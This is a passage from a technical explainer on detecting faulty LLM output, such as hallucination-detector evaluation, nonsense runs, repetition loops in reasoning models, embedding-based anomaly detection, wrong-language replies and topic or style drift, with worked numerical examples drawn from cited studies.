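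*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgments on 200 answers, many of them chosen because ROUGE and an AI judge, GPT-4o mini, disagreed. People agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of the judge's. The detectors' measured performance depended heavily on which labels were used. For Mistral 7B on one set of questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's.

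ROUGE's labelling mistakes can favour some detectors over others because they depend on answer length. ROUGE marked answers of more than 100 tokens as wrong whether or not they were, so a detector that gives long answers high scores appears to be good at finding errors. One such detector, Eigenscore, had a correlation of 0.89 with answer length for Mistral 7B. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that mistakes unrelated to a detector's scores pull its AUROC towards 0.5 but, on average, leave the ranking of detectors unchanged.

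Refusals are another source of disagreement. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, while *CHORD* (2026) groups it with the correct answers. A detector that mainly responds to hesitant wording would do well under the first rule and badly under the second.

Length can skew results even when the labels are right, because a longer reply has more chances to contain an error. If each sentence has a 10% chance of an error, 19% of two-sentence replies and 79% of fifteen-sentence replies will have at least one. For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues found that counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of their 46 measures of uncertainty. When they compared only replies of similar length, the AUROC for token count fell to between 0.54 and 0.57.

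One way to test detectors fairly is to match correct and hallucinated answers by length before scoring. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) did this for four models on two sets of questions. After matching, length alone had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, where 0.50 is chance.

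## How are loops and runs of nonsense found?

When a model gets stuck in a loop, such as a reply that keeps repeating "and will arrive on Thursday", each copy makes the next one easier to predict, so surprisal and entropy fall towards zero. In a run of nonsense, many tokens in a row are improbable. A detector that flags improbable tokens can therefore find nonsense, but it will miss loops.

### Runs of nonsense

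On the evening of February 20, 2024, ChatGPT started giving nonsensical answers. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI acknowledged the problem on its status page at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time and listed it as resolved at 11:14 the next morning. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), after the company introduced an optimization, the programs that do the model's arithmetic gave wrong results on some configurations of graphics processors. The model then chose slightly wrong numbers from its list of tokens, producing words that made no sense together.

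In August 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, reported something similar. One user who asked for a PDF got a reply that began "match it without and your they and two for planets", according to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026). The cause is unclear, and the only explanation was a message that called the reply a "rare temporary generation glitch". The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes this message to the company, but Gizmodo treats it as Grok's own answer to a complaint, which would make it very weak evidence of the cause.

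Every word in the Grok reply is ordinary English, so the reply would pass a script check and a dictionary look-up. A better test is the average surprisal over a sliding window of, for example, 20 tokens. Suppose that surprisal in normal replies has a mean of 2 bits and a standard deviation of 3 bits. A single token at 8 bits is only two standard deviations above the mean. The average of 20 tokens varies much less, with a standard deviation of 3/√20 ≈ 0.67 bits if the tokens are independent. A window that averages 6 bits is therefore about six standard deviations above the mean, even if no token in it would be flagged on its own. Real tokens are not independent, so a developer should set the threshold by measuring windows from real replies.

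Subtracting the entropy from the surprisal helps with single tokens but may be a mistake with runs of nonsense. After a few senseless words, the model can no longer predict much, so its entropy probably rises too. If the surprisal averages 11 bits and the entropy 9, the difference is only 2 bits.

OpenAI does not say in its explanation what probabilities the faulty server computed for the wrong tokens. A correct re-run or a second model is therefore a safer reference than the server's log, as it is for a single stray token. Even then, a list of surnames, a column of serial numbers or a quotation in a language the model handles poorly can have high surprisal throughout.

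### Why a loop keeps going

A model computes each token using *attention*, which gives every earlier token a weight. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that most of the weight goes to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent tokens are copies of one phrase, the model bases its prediction largely on those copies, which makes another copy more likely. That copy then joins the recent tokens, and the process repeats.

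If a model has a 5% chance of leaving a loop after each copy, it will write 20 copies on average. If the chance falls to 0.1%, it will write 1,000. Duan and colleagues observed that entropy drops abruptly when a loop begins. They also found that the model's internal vectors for the same token became almost identical across successive copies.

Software that saves memory can make loops worse. A server normally keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a *KV cache*, but some servers discard the results for tokens that have received little attention. In a loop, the repeated tokens receive the most attention, so the server keeps their results and discards those for the more varied text that came before. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts designed to cause loops. On one set of prompts, Qwen3-1.7B looped in 93.5% of runs with a full cache and in 99.8%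 with a method that discards results this way.

### Why reasoning models brought loops back

Loops became less common as models grew and developers improved their training data. They returned with *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. All nine open reasoning models tested in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looped at low temperatures on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest.

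When the most probable token was always picked, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its replies, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a main cause of the looping, because a model that had copied QwQ-32B perfectly would loop no more often than QwQ-32B does.

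Their explanation starts from the fact that some steps are harder to learn than others. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to re-check a fact 30% of the time. The student learns when to re-check, but it cannot tell which of n possible next steps is the right one. The best it can do in training is to spread the 70% evenly over all of them:

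p(re-check) = 0.3, and p(each next step) = 0.7 / n

With n = 5, each next step has a probability of 0.14, so re-checking is now the most probable choice. At temperature zero the student always re-checks, returns to the same point, and re-checks again. Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a path-finding puzzle with the same proportions, and the models looped at low temperatures.

They describe a second way a model can get into a loop, in which it makes progress but repeats a mistake. In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B misapplied the rule for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times.

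Raising the temperature makes loops rarer because the model samples less probable steps more often. But the model still gives the right step too little probability, so its replies remain longer than necessary. Pipis and colleagues therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap.

Duan and colleagues studied loops with LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to cause them, such as long division to hundreds of decimal places and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguish *numerical loops*, which repeat digits, from *statement loops*, which repeat sentences. Numerical loops occurred in models of every type. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, affecting 4 to 45% of replies from open reasoning models but less than 3% of those from other open models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, looped on about 5 to 7% of the problems, and nearly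 all of these loops were numerical.

Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models in a family loop more, while Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between model size and looping. Their settings differed in several ways. For instance, Duan and colleagues ran the open models with a mild penalty on repeated tokens.

### Measuring repetition in the text

The simplest loop detectors need only the text. Most of them count *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens or words. The table shows four measures for a 15-word loop ("will arrive on Thursday and" written three times) and for the first ten words of the Grok reply.

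| | Loop | Grok's nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Count of the most frequent 3-gram | 3 | 1 |
| Seq-rep-3 | 1 − 5/13 = 0.62 | 1 − 8/8 = 0 |
| Type-token ratio | 5/15 = 0.33 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Compression ratio | 30/84 = 0.36 | 1 |

*Seq-rep-n* is the share of n-grams that repeat an earlier one:

seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (number of all n-grams)

The loop contains 13 three-word runs, but only 5 distinct ones. The *type-token ratio* is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words.

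The *compression ratio* is the size of the text after lossless compression divided by its size before. The phrase has 28 characters if we count a space after every word, so the loop has 84. An imaginary compressor that writes a repeated phrase once and adds "×3" would need 30 characters. Real compressors shrink such short strings poorly, but on a long loop the ratio approaches zero. Some programs report the inverse, so a reader has to check whether a high or low value means repetitive text.

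The nonsense looks like normal, varied prose on all four measures, so a system that checks only for repetition would not have flagged the replies from either incident.

With access to the model's probabilities, a detector can also use *windowed entropy*, the average entropy over the last few tokens. A single token with an entropy near zero means little, because the end of a long word or the "States" after "United" is nearly certain in any text. Suppose the entropies in the three copies of the phrase are as follows:

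| | will | arrive | on | Thursday | and | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 bits |
| Second copy | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 bits |
| Third copy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 bits |

An alarm threshold of 0.3 bits on a five-word window would leave the first two copies alone and catch the third.

The window has to be longer than the repeated passage, at least for the text measures. A five-token loop that fills a 256-token window has a type-token ratio of at most 5/256, or about 0.02. A loop that repeats a 300-token paragraph has no complete repeat inside that window, so its ratio may look normal. Counting over the whole reply avoids this problem but takes longer to give a result. Under Pipis and colleagues' rule, a reply loops if some 30-gram appears at least 20 times. If the repeated paragraph has 200 tokens, the model has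 to write about 3,800 tokens before the rule applies, so the rule is better suited to labelling finished replies than to stopping a live one.

Xu and colleagues' program, LoopGuard, checks the last 256 tokens for three warning signs: a type-token ratio below 0.2, a compression ratio below 0.12, and at least six steps in a row where the most likely token has a probability above 0.9. It raises an alarm if at least two signs are present and there is evidence that the repetition is continuing. It then deletes the repeated passages from the KV cache and lets the model continue.

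On prompts where every unguarded run looped, LoopGuard reduced the loop rate to 1.3%. A version that relied on high probabilities alone reduced it only to 35.4%, although it intervened more often (7.6 times per reply, compared with 4.8 for LoopGuard). It also intervened too early in 21.2% of cases, compared with 1.7% for LoopGuard. Xu and colleagues point out that ordinary formatting can also be highly predictable, so high probability alone is a poor sign of a loop. They tested two small models, of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones.

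### Repetition that belongs in the text

Plenty of good text is repetitive. Songs have refrains, programs declare many variables in the same form, and a data file may use the same field names a thousand times. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the digits 142857, so a correct answer to 500 places looks very much like a numerical loop. Duan and colleagues allowed for this by asking for at most 500 digits and counting repeated digits as a loop only beyond 500 tokens.

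For example, suppose the shop's chatbot lists 50 products, each with a different two-word name followed by "in stock, ships in two days". Of the 397 four-word runs in this list, 147 repeat an earlier one, so seq-rep-4 is 0.37. A threshold of 0.3 would block this list, even though it is a good answer. A longer n helps here because no run of seven or more words occurs twice. A longer n would not help with a refrain, which repeats word for word.

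Other clues are whether the user asked for the repetition, whether the copies differ, and whether the repetition stops. A chorus comes back three or four times with verses in between, whereas a loop often continues until the reply reaches its length limit. A detector can therefore allow a few copies and flag the reply only if the repetition continues.

Instead of detecting repetition, some developers lower the probability of any token that has already appeared. This also penalises useful repetition, such as the symbols that a mathematical argument has to repeat. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a *frequency penalty*, which grows with each appearance of a token, cut a 7B reasoning model's accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 90.8% to 43.8%.

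### Loops that change their wording

Reasoning models often repeat an idea in slightly different words, which n-gram counts can miss. Xie and colleagues call such text "word salad", by which they mean repetition, not nonsense like Grok's. They split the model's reasoning at each blank line and used a small language model to turn each chunk into a vector. They counted a chunk as repetitive if its vector was almost identical to an earlier chunk's (a similarity of at least 0.99).

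By this measure, repetition made up more than 55% of the tokens that three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models wrote at temperature zero on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the 7B Qwen version, the share of repetitive chunks fell from 73% at temperature zero to 25% at 0.6, which is closer to ordinary use.

Comparing every chunk with every earlier one is slow, since a chain of 500 chunks needs almost 125,000 comparisons. Xie and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe that uses one hidden state per chunk, taken at the blank-line token. They labelled the training data using these pairwise comparisons, then marked everything after the start of a sustained run of repetition as part of the loop.

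For the 7B Qwen model, the probe's per-chunk AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99 on four test sets, except for 0.80 on the 2025 AIME problems at a temperature of 0.6. The result shows only that hidden states inside a loop differ from those outside. That difference is enough for a detector, but it does not establish that the models are "self-aware" of their loops, as Xie and colleagues describe them.

After two flagged chunks in a row, their program cuts off the reasoning and adds a prompt for the model to finish its answer within a fixed number of tokens. The table shows the effect on the 7B Qwen model's answers to GPQA-Diamond.

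| | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, original | 12,974 tokens | 45.0% |
| Temperature 0, with cutting | 6,027 tokens | 42.4% |
| Temperature 0.6, original | 6,201 tokens | 43.4% |
| Temperature 0.6, with cutting | 5,345 tokens | 43.4% |

The savings are much smaller at the more realistic temperature, where there is less repetition to remove. The prompt after the cut is also essential. Without it, cutting reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 89.8% to 78.2%. Many of the replies that the program cut would evidently have reached a right answer, so an alarm should not simply end the reply.

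### Adding up weak signs over several sentences

A statement loop often starts before any sentence repeats. Duan and colleagues sorted sentences into 200 groups by the model's hidden states and found that the model began to cycle through the same few groups while its wording still varied. Many sentences in this phase began with words like "But" or "Wait", as the model again attempted a problem it could not solve.

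One such sentence proves nothing, since good reasoning also contains second thoughts. Duan and colleagues therefore add up the evidence with the *cumulative sum*, a standard method for detecting a lasting change in a series of measurements. A linear probe first gives each sentence i a score xᵢ, which is higher the more its average hidden state resembles those inside a loop. The detector then computes

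Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

where r is the average score in normal text. Scores above r increase the sum and scores below r reduce it, but it never falls below zero, so a long stretch of normal text cannot build up credit that would delay a later alarm. The detector raises an alarm when S has been above a threshold h for p sentences in a row.

Here is an example with r = 0.2, h = 1.5 and p = 2:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
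|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| S | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The high score of sentence 2 does not raise an alarm by itself. The sum first passes 1.5 at sentence 5 and is still above 1.5 at sentence 6, where the alarm goes off. A detector that flagged any single score above 0.85 would have raised the alarm at sentence 2.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on eight reasoning models, with at least 50 looping and 50 normal replies for each. In 64 to 76% of the looping replies, depending on the model, it raised an alarm before the text began to repeat, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It raised a false alarm in 24 to 34% of the normal replies. Without the requirement that S stay above the threshold, the false-alarm rate was 40 to 62%.

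Recognising a loop that has already begun is far easier. In the two models that Duan and colleagues examined most closely, a linear probe separated looping text from normal text with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

The false-alarm rates would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most replies are normal. Qwen3-8B fell into a statement loop on 1.5% of a sample of questions from SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. For this model, the detector caught 64% of loops early and had a false-alarm rate of 30%. If these rates held for 10,000 such replies, it would catch 96 of the 150 loops and raise 2,955 false alarms. About 3% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 68% in a test set that is half loops. For a distilled 14B Qwen model, which looped more often (6.25%), about 15% would be correct.

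The false-alarm rate may be lower on everyday questions, because the normal replies in the test came from LoopBench problems, which are hard and often lead models to reconsider their reasoning. Even so, an early alarm with this accuracy is better used to start a closer check, such as counting n-grams in the next thousand tokens, than to interrupt the model.

### Attention as an early sign

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, present RADAR, a detector that looks for the change in attention itself. It distinguishes direct answers, useful reflection, excessive reflection and persistent loops. It uses three numbers: the trend in how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its own reply, the length of the reply so far, and *cross-context token similarity*.

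The last of these compares how attention is spread over the same words in the prompt and in the reply. Suppose "parcel" and "Thursday" are the only words in both. If "parcel" gets 60% of the attention within the prompt but 10% within the reply, "Thursday" gets 40% and 90%, and the similarity is

1 − ½ × (|0.6 − 0.1| + |0.4 − 0.9|) = 0.5

In one of the models, the similarity averaged 0.81 for direct answers and 0.71 for useful reflection, but 0.39 for loops and 0.12 for excessive reflection.

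RADAR identified the right category in 89.8% of cases on average across five models. Reply length may explain part of this accuracy, since direct answers are usually short.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately caused the loops, using either prompts designed to make a model keep generating text or questions that lacked a necessary premise. The table shows the average token position at which repetition began and the average positions at which RADAR's combined probability for the two harmful categories first reached 50% and 80%.

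| Cause | Repetition begins | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recur, an attack that prolongs reflection | 994 | 75 | 1,052 |
| LoopLLM, an attack that causes repetition | 2,141 | 997 | 1,677 |
| Missing premise | 4,447 | 450 | 1,004 |

A threshold of 50% gives a long warning in all three cases, while 80% is too late for the first. But the table covers only successful attacks, so it gives no false-alarm rate for either threshold.

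When Zhang and colleagues used RADAR's alarms to shift the model's attention back towards its normal pattern, the average loop rate under attack fell from 37.0% to 27.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose in four of the five models and fell by 0.8 percentage points in the fifth. Spontaneous loops were too rare to collect in large numbers, so Zhang and colleagues could not test the method on them systematically.

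## How are unusual patterns across a whole response found?

A reply that uses two hundred words where twenty would do may contain no stray token, clashing word or loop, so a detector has to give the whole reply one score to catch it. The detector can score every token and combine the results, or measure the reply as a whole, for example by its length, its language or a vector that represents its meaning.

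### Combining token scores

Researchers call the combining step *pooling*. The table shows four common methods applied to two four-token replies, one with token scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 and the other with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3. T is the number of tokens.

| Method | Calculation | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of the scores / T | 2 | 3 |
| Maximum | highest score | 5 | 3 |
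| Top-k, with k = 2 | mean of the k highest scores | 3 | 3 |
| Log-sum-exp | log [(sum of e^score) / T] | 3.67 | 3 |

The mean ranks the second reply as more anomalous, the maximum ranks the first higher, and top-k does not distinguish between them. Log-sum-exp lies between the mean and the maximum because the exponential gives high scores extra weight while still counting the others.

The best method depends on how the fault is spread across the reply. Suppose normal replies have 200 tokens, with a mean surprisal of 2 bits per token and a standard deviation of 2 bits. If the tokens are independent, a reply's average surprisal has a standard error of 2/√200 ≈ 0.14 bits. Replacing one 2-bit token with a 14-bit token raises the average by only 12/200 = 0.06 bits, less than half a standard error, so the average doesn't reveal the change. But the new token's surprisal is six standard deviations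 above the mean, so it is easy to detect from the reply's maximum surprisal.

Suppose instead that every token's surprisal rises by 0.5 bits, perhaps because the reply has an unusual style. Each token's surprisal rises by only a quarter of a standard deviation, which is too little to detect in a single token. But the average also rises by 0.5 bits, which is about 3.5 standard errors.

In real text, token surprisals are correlated, since a difficult subject can raise many of them together. If 200 tokens carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the standard error would double and the same shift would be about 1.8 standard errors. The maximum is also less reliable than the example suggests, because surprisal cannot fall below zero and usually has a long upper tail. If surprisal followed an exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, about one normal reply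 in six would contain a token above 14 bits.

Qian and colleagues compared ways of pooling the token scores from their detector, DiFA, on the same three datasets of human-written text. The table shows the AUROC for whole documents.

| | Text messages | Reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.758 |
| Maximum | 0.895 | 0.971 | 0.706 |
| Top-k | 0.871 | 0.973 | 0.769 |
| Learned mixture | 0.907 | 0.978 | 0.731 |

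The maximum word score works better than the mean on text messages, where a single gibberish word can stand out sharply. The mean works better on grammar, possibly because a small error such as a wrong ending scores no higher than some correct words do by chance.

The learned mixture uses a small network, trained on artificially damaged documents, to weight four pooled scores differently for each document. On grammar, it has a lower AUROC than plain top-k but a slightly higher AUPRC (0.379 against 0.354). Averaged over the three datasets, the two methods have almost the same AUROC (0.872 and 0.871), so top-k is a sensible first choice for anyone who doesn't want to train a network.

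No pooling method can find a fault that leaves every token score normal, such as the excess length of the two-hundred-word parcel reply.

### One vector for the whole response

An *embedding model* turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar vectors. The model typically computes a vector for each token, then averages these vectors or keeps only the last one. A detector compares the response's vector with the vectors of normal responses.

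The *nearest-neighbour* method measures the distance from a new reply to its k-th closest normal reply. It works like TokenCore's memory bank but stores one vector per reply, so it needs far less space.

An *isolation forest* cuts the data at random until each reply is alone. Suppose 99 replies have 18 to 25 words and one has 200. A random cut between 18 and 200 words has a 96% chance of falling above 25, which isolates the long reply immediately. Separating a 20-word reply from its neighbours takes several more cuts. The forest repeats this process many times and gives high anomaly scores to replies that need few cuts on average. With embeddings, it cuts along the dimensions of the vector instead of word count.

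*One-class* detectors learn a boundary around normal data. A one-class support vector machine transforms the vectors and separates them from the origin by the widest possible margin. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map normal texts into a small sphere, then scores each text by its distance from the centre.

*TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) combined ten general detectors with 33 ways of turning a text into a vector. Its 12 tests used human-written text, including news, emails, film reviews and encyclopedia entries. The table shows the average AUROC of four of the detectors.

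| | Average over all embeddings | Best embedding for each test |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.777 | 0.907 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.747 | 0.897 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.701 | 0.850 |
| Isolation forest | 0.680 | 0.805 |

The best embedding raised each detector's AUROC by 0.12 to 0.15, while the gap between the best and worst of these detectors was about 0.10. The choice of embedding therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of detector. The scores in the right-hand column are optimistic because Xiao and Fan picked the best embedding after seeing the test results. Deep detectors did no better than simpler ones when both used embeddings from large language models.

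A poor embedding can also make embedding-based detection look worse than it is. *NLP-ADBench* (2024) compared detectors that use OpenAI embeddings with detectors that read the text directly. On news topics, the embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.923, against 0.605 for CVDD, which reads the text word by word. On text-message spam, they reached 0.719, against 0.940 for DATE, which trains a language model on the normal messages. But in Xiao and Fan's spam test, an embedding based on Llama 2 averaged 0.914, while OpenAI's largest averaged 0.654 and DATE reached 0.729. The weak spam result in *NLP-ADBench* therefore probably came from the particular embedding it used.

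*Beyond a Single Perspective* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines several embeddings of a text instead of choosing one. Its detector compresses and rebuilds each embedding, as DiFA does for single words. It also learns to match the compressed versions of the same normal text, so a mismatch is further evidence of an anomaly. A small network sets how much weight each embedding gets for that text.

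Embeddings work best when the anomaly is a change of subject. One of Xiao and Fan's tests treated positive film reviews as normal and negative ones as anomalies. No embedding averaged an AUROC above 0.565 across the detectors, and many were below 0.5. *TAD-Bench* (2025) concludes that embedding detectors handle explicit patterns well but perform poorly on anomalies that depend on wider context. In the shop's case, such a detector would probably flag a reply about gardening but could easily miss a rude reply about a parcel.

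### Length and format

Features with a plain meaning, such as word count, are easier to interpret than a distance between vectors. A person who sees an alarm labeled "ten times the usual length" knows what to check.

The normal length of a response varies with the request. *Prompt Sentiment* (2025) found that models wrote essays and blog posts 8.1% longer than usual after positively worded prompts, while replies to negative prompts were 17.6% shorter. If a shop measured normal length from its replies to cheerful enquiries, ordinary replies to complaints could look too short.

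Response length can also vary when the prompt stays the same. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models each prompt five times and measured the relative variation in length, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. One prompt asked for a story in 100 sections, about 20,000 words in total. GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words with a relative variation of 33.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's relative variation was only 1.9%, but it averaged 176 words and wrote two sections each time.

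Claude's stories were all far too short, so a detector that compared a new one with earlier ones would not detect the problem. It would have to compare the story's length with the length the user asked for. Both models are old, and current ones may do much better on the same request.

A program can also detect missing sections. Some models tested by He and colleagues stopped after 10 of 40 sections, while others wrote the first few and then jumped to the last. The program should check that every section number is present, because checking only for the final heading would miss the jump. The models failed about half the time when asked for up to 50 sections, and none completed a request for more than 50.

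Other format checks depend on the task. An invoice should have a total, and a reply meant for another program may have to be valid JSON, a common data format. These checks are precise and take little compute, but someone has to specify the required format first.

### Replies in the wrong language

Researchers call it *language confusion* when a model replies in a language other than the one the user wanted, whether the user named that language or just wrote in it. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) also applies the term to replies that switch language partway through.

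In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) measured how much of a model's output was in the wrong language in three ways. They checked the script of each token, then ran a language identifier, a program that recognises languages from their words and spelling, on each line and on the whole reply. They asked Llama 3 8B to summarise news articles, using prompts that were written in the target language but did not say which language to use. The table shows the results.

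| Target language | By token | By line | By whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.24% | 47.14% | 40.6% |
| Thai | 86.03% | 99.80% | 99.39% |

The script check finds the failures in Thai but misses nearly all of those in French, because French and English use the same alphabet. When the prompt named the language, all three figures for French fell below 0.4%. Llama 3 8B dates from 2024, so these rates are more useful for comparing the measures than for judging how current models behave.

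A common benchmark measure is the *line-level pass rate*. As *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) defines it, a reply passes only if the language identifier assigns every line to the right language. Longer replies are therefore more likely to fail because of identifier errors. If the identifier mislabels 1% of lines and its errors are independent, about 18% of correct 20-line replies will fail.

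*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reports that top models such as GPT-4o score 96 to 98% on this benchmark. It estimates that a service with 2 billion queries a day would therefore answer more than 40 million of them in the wrong language. The true number may be much lower, because the estimate assumes that everyday requests are as hard as the benchmark, which includes English prompts that ask for an answer in another language.

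Tests of newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, covered up to 203 languages. Most short stories and conversations were in the requested language. In longer writing, all five models did almost perfectly in the languages with the most available text, but their results differed clearly in the languages with the least. Language identifiers may be less accurate for these languages too, so a shop that serves people who speak them should test the identifier before relying on its alarms.

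Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, looked for smaller intrusions. They had models translate English sentences into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using only sentences whose reference translations contained no Latin letters. The table shows the share of replies with at least one character from the wrong script.

| | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
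| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

All four models have successors. Even so, at a rate of 0.5%, a service that sends 100,000 such replies a day would send 500 with an intrusion.

The model's own surprisal is a poor guide to switches into the wrong language. Zhang and colleagues examined the points where Qwen3-8B might make such a switch and found that a token in the wrong language was its first choice, and so had low surprisal, 57% of the time.

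Mixed languages are often correct, as in a Thai explanation of a Python program. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, handle this with a list of permitted items, such as numbers, people's names and platform names. They then compute

contamination = units in the wrong language / all units

A unit is a word in Latin letters, a number or an unbroken run of Chinese characters. In a Chinese reply, "Zoom" is allowed, but the "Room" in "Room 327" counts as contamination. Because a whole Chinese clause can count as one unit, a single English word can sharply raise the contamination ratio of a short reply. Human reviewers checked 300 routine outputs and corrected 7.3% of the labels the rules had assigned for meaning, language and format.

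A detector should also judge the answer separately from any visible reasoning, because English reasoning before a French answer is normal. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that most of the models it tested reasoned mainly in English, whatever the language of the prompt.

A sudden rise in wrong-language replies can reveal that a change to the model has gone wrong. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), researchers used English examples to make Qwen2 forget certain information. The model then gave most of its answers in Chinese, regardless of the language of the question.

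### Changes of topic and style

A reply can also drift off topic. In an example from *Idea-Gated Transformers* (2025), a model continues a sentence about a bat flying out of a cave, then writes that Batman is a fictional superhero. Both sentences are fluent, and "bat" makes "Batman" a likely continuation, so surprisal may stay low.

A detector can measure such drift by embedding the beginning and the end of the reply separately:

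drift = 1 − cosine similarity of the two vectors

The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the beginning has the vector (1, 0) and the end has (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.6 and the drift is 0.4.

Whether 0.4 is high depends on the kind of text. *Projected Autoregression* (2026), which also compares beginnings with endings, reports drift above 0.88 for every text generator it tested, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have been useless there. Good replies also change subject when a customer asks two questions, so comparing each part of the reply with the request may work better than comparing the parts with each other.

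Another option is to ask a language model to find the passage that does not belong. In *Can LLMs Find a Needle in a Haystack?*, Barrett, Bajaj and Kingan (2025) found that language models beat earlier methods at sorting passages into normal and anomalous classes, but did markedly worse when they had to find anomalies without such supervision. A developer using this method should therefore probably tell the model what the reply is supposed to be about.

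Models also fail to keep to assigned themes in very long texts. In one test, He and colleagues prompted models to write 500 sections, 100 of which had special requirements, such as a theme or a keyword. No model met the requirements in more than 40 of those 100.

In a long conversation, an unusual change can be spread over many replies. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that replies drift from the user's original instructions, but that the drift tends to level off and that reminders reduce it. Once the drift has levelled off, each reply may closely resemble the one before, so a detector should compare replies with the original instructions as well as with the previous reply.

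*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a different pattern, a model's gradual drift away from its usual assistant role. It averages the model's internal activations over each reply and measures how far they lie along a direction that separates the assistant from other roles. In three open models, drift was most common in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while the models generally stayed in role during coding conversations. A threshold set on coding conversations might therefore flag many therapy and philosophy conversations.

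Style can change while the topic stays the same. If a reply about a parcel turns into couplets about a depot, the topic may change little, but the average line might shrink from 15 words to 7. A detector can compare the two halves of a reply by line length, sentence length, punctuation and the use of common words such as "I" and "the", then check whether they differ more than the halves of normal replies do.

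Evidence on style alone is harder to find. Xiao and Fan treated emails from two accounts at the energy company Enron as normal and emails from other accounts as anomalies. The best combination of embedding and detector reached an AUROC of 0.99. But the emails probably also differed in their subjects, names and signatures, so the detector may not have relied on style.

### Matching the reference to the task

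Whether a text is anomalous depends on the texts it is compared with, so a poem is anomalous among invoices. In *AD-NLP*, Bejan, Manolache and Popescu (2023) applied this in their tests of human-written text by treating each class in turn as normal and all the others as anomalous.

If a company's reference contains only invoices, a detector will flag every poem, including those that users asked for. Adding poems to the reference can make the detector miss poems that users didn't ask for. Suppose the reference holds 990 invoices and 10 poems, and the detector measures the distance to the third-nearest neighbour. When a user asks for an invoice and gets a poem, the poem may lie close to the ten stored poems and receive a low score.

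A detector should compare a reply only with replies to similar requests. A developer can keep a separate set of reference replies for each task, or find the stored prompts most like the new one and use their replies. The request then provides the context for judging the reply, as an order record does for checking a weekday.

Narrow references contain fewer examples. If a company divides 10,000 stored replies equally among 100 tasks, each task has only 100 replies. A threshold that 1% of normal replies should exceed then depends on a single stored reply, so one unusually long or oddly worded example could move it a long way. Grouping similar tasks gives a steadier threshold but a less exact match. Stored replies aren't needed to check length or language when the user specifies them, as in a request for fifty words in French.

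## What can be detected when each response looks normal?

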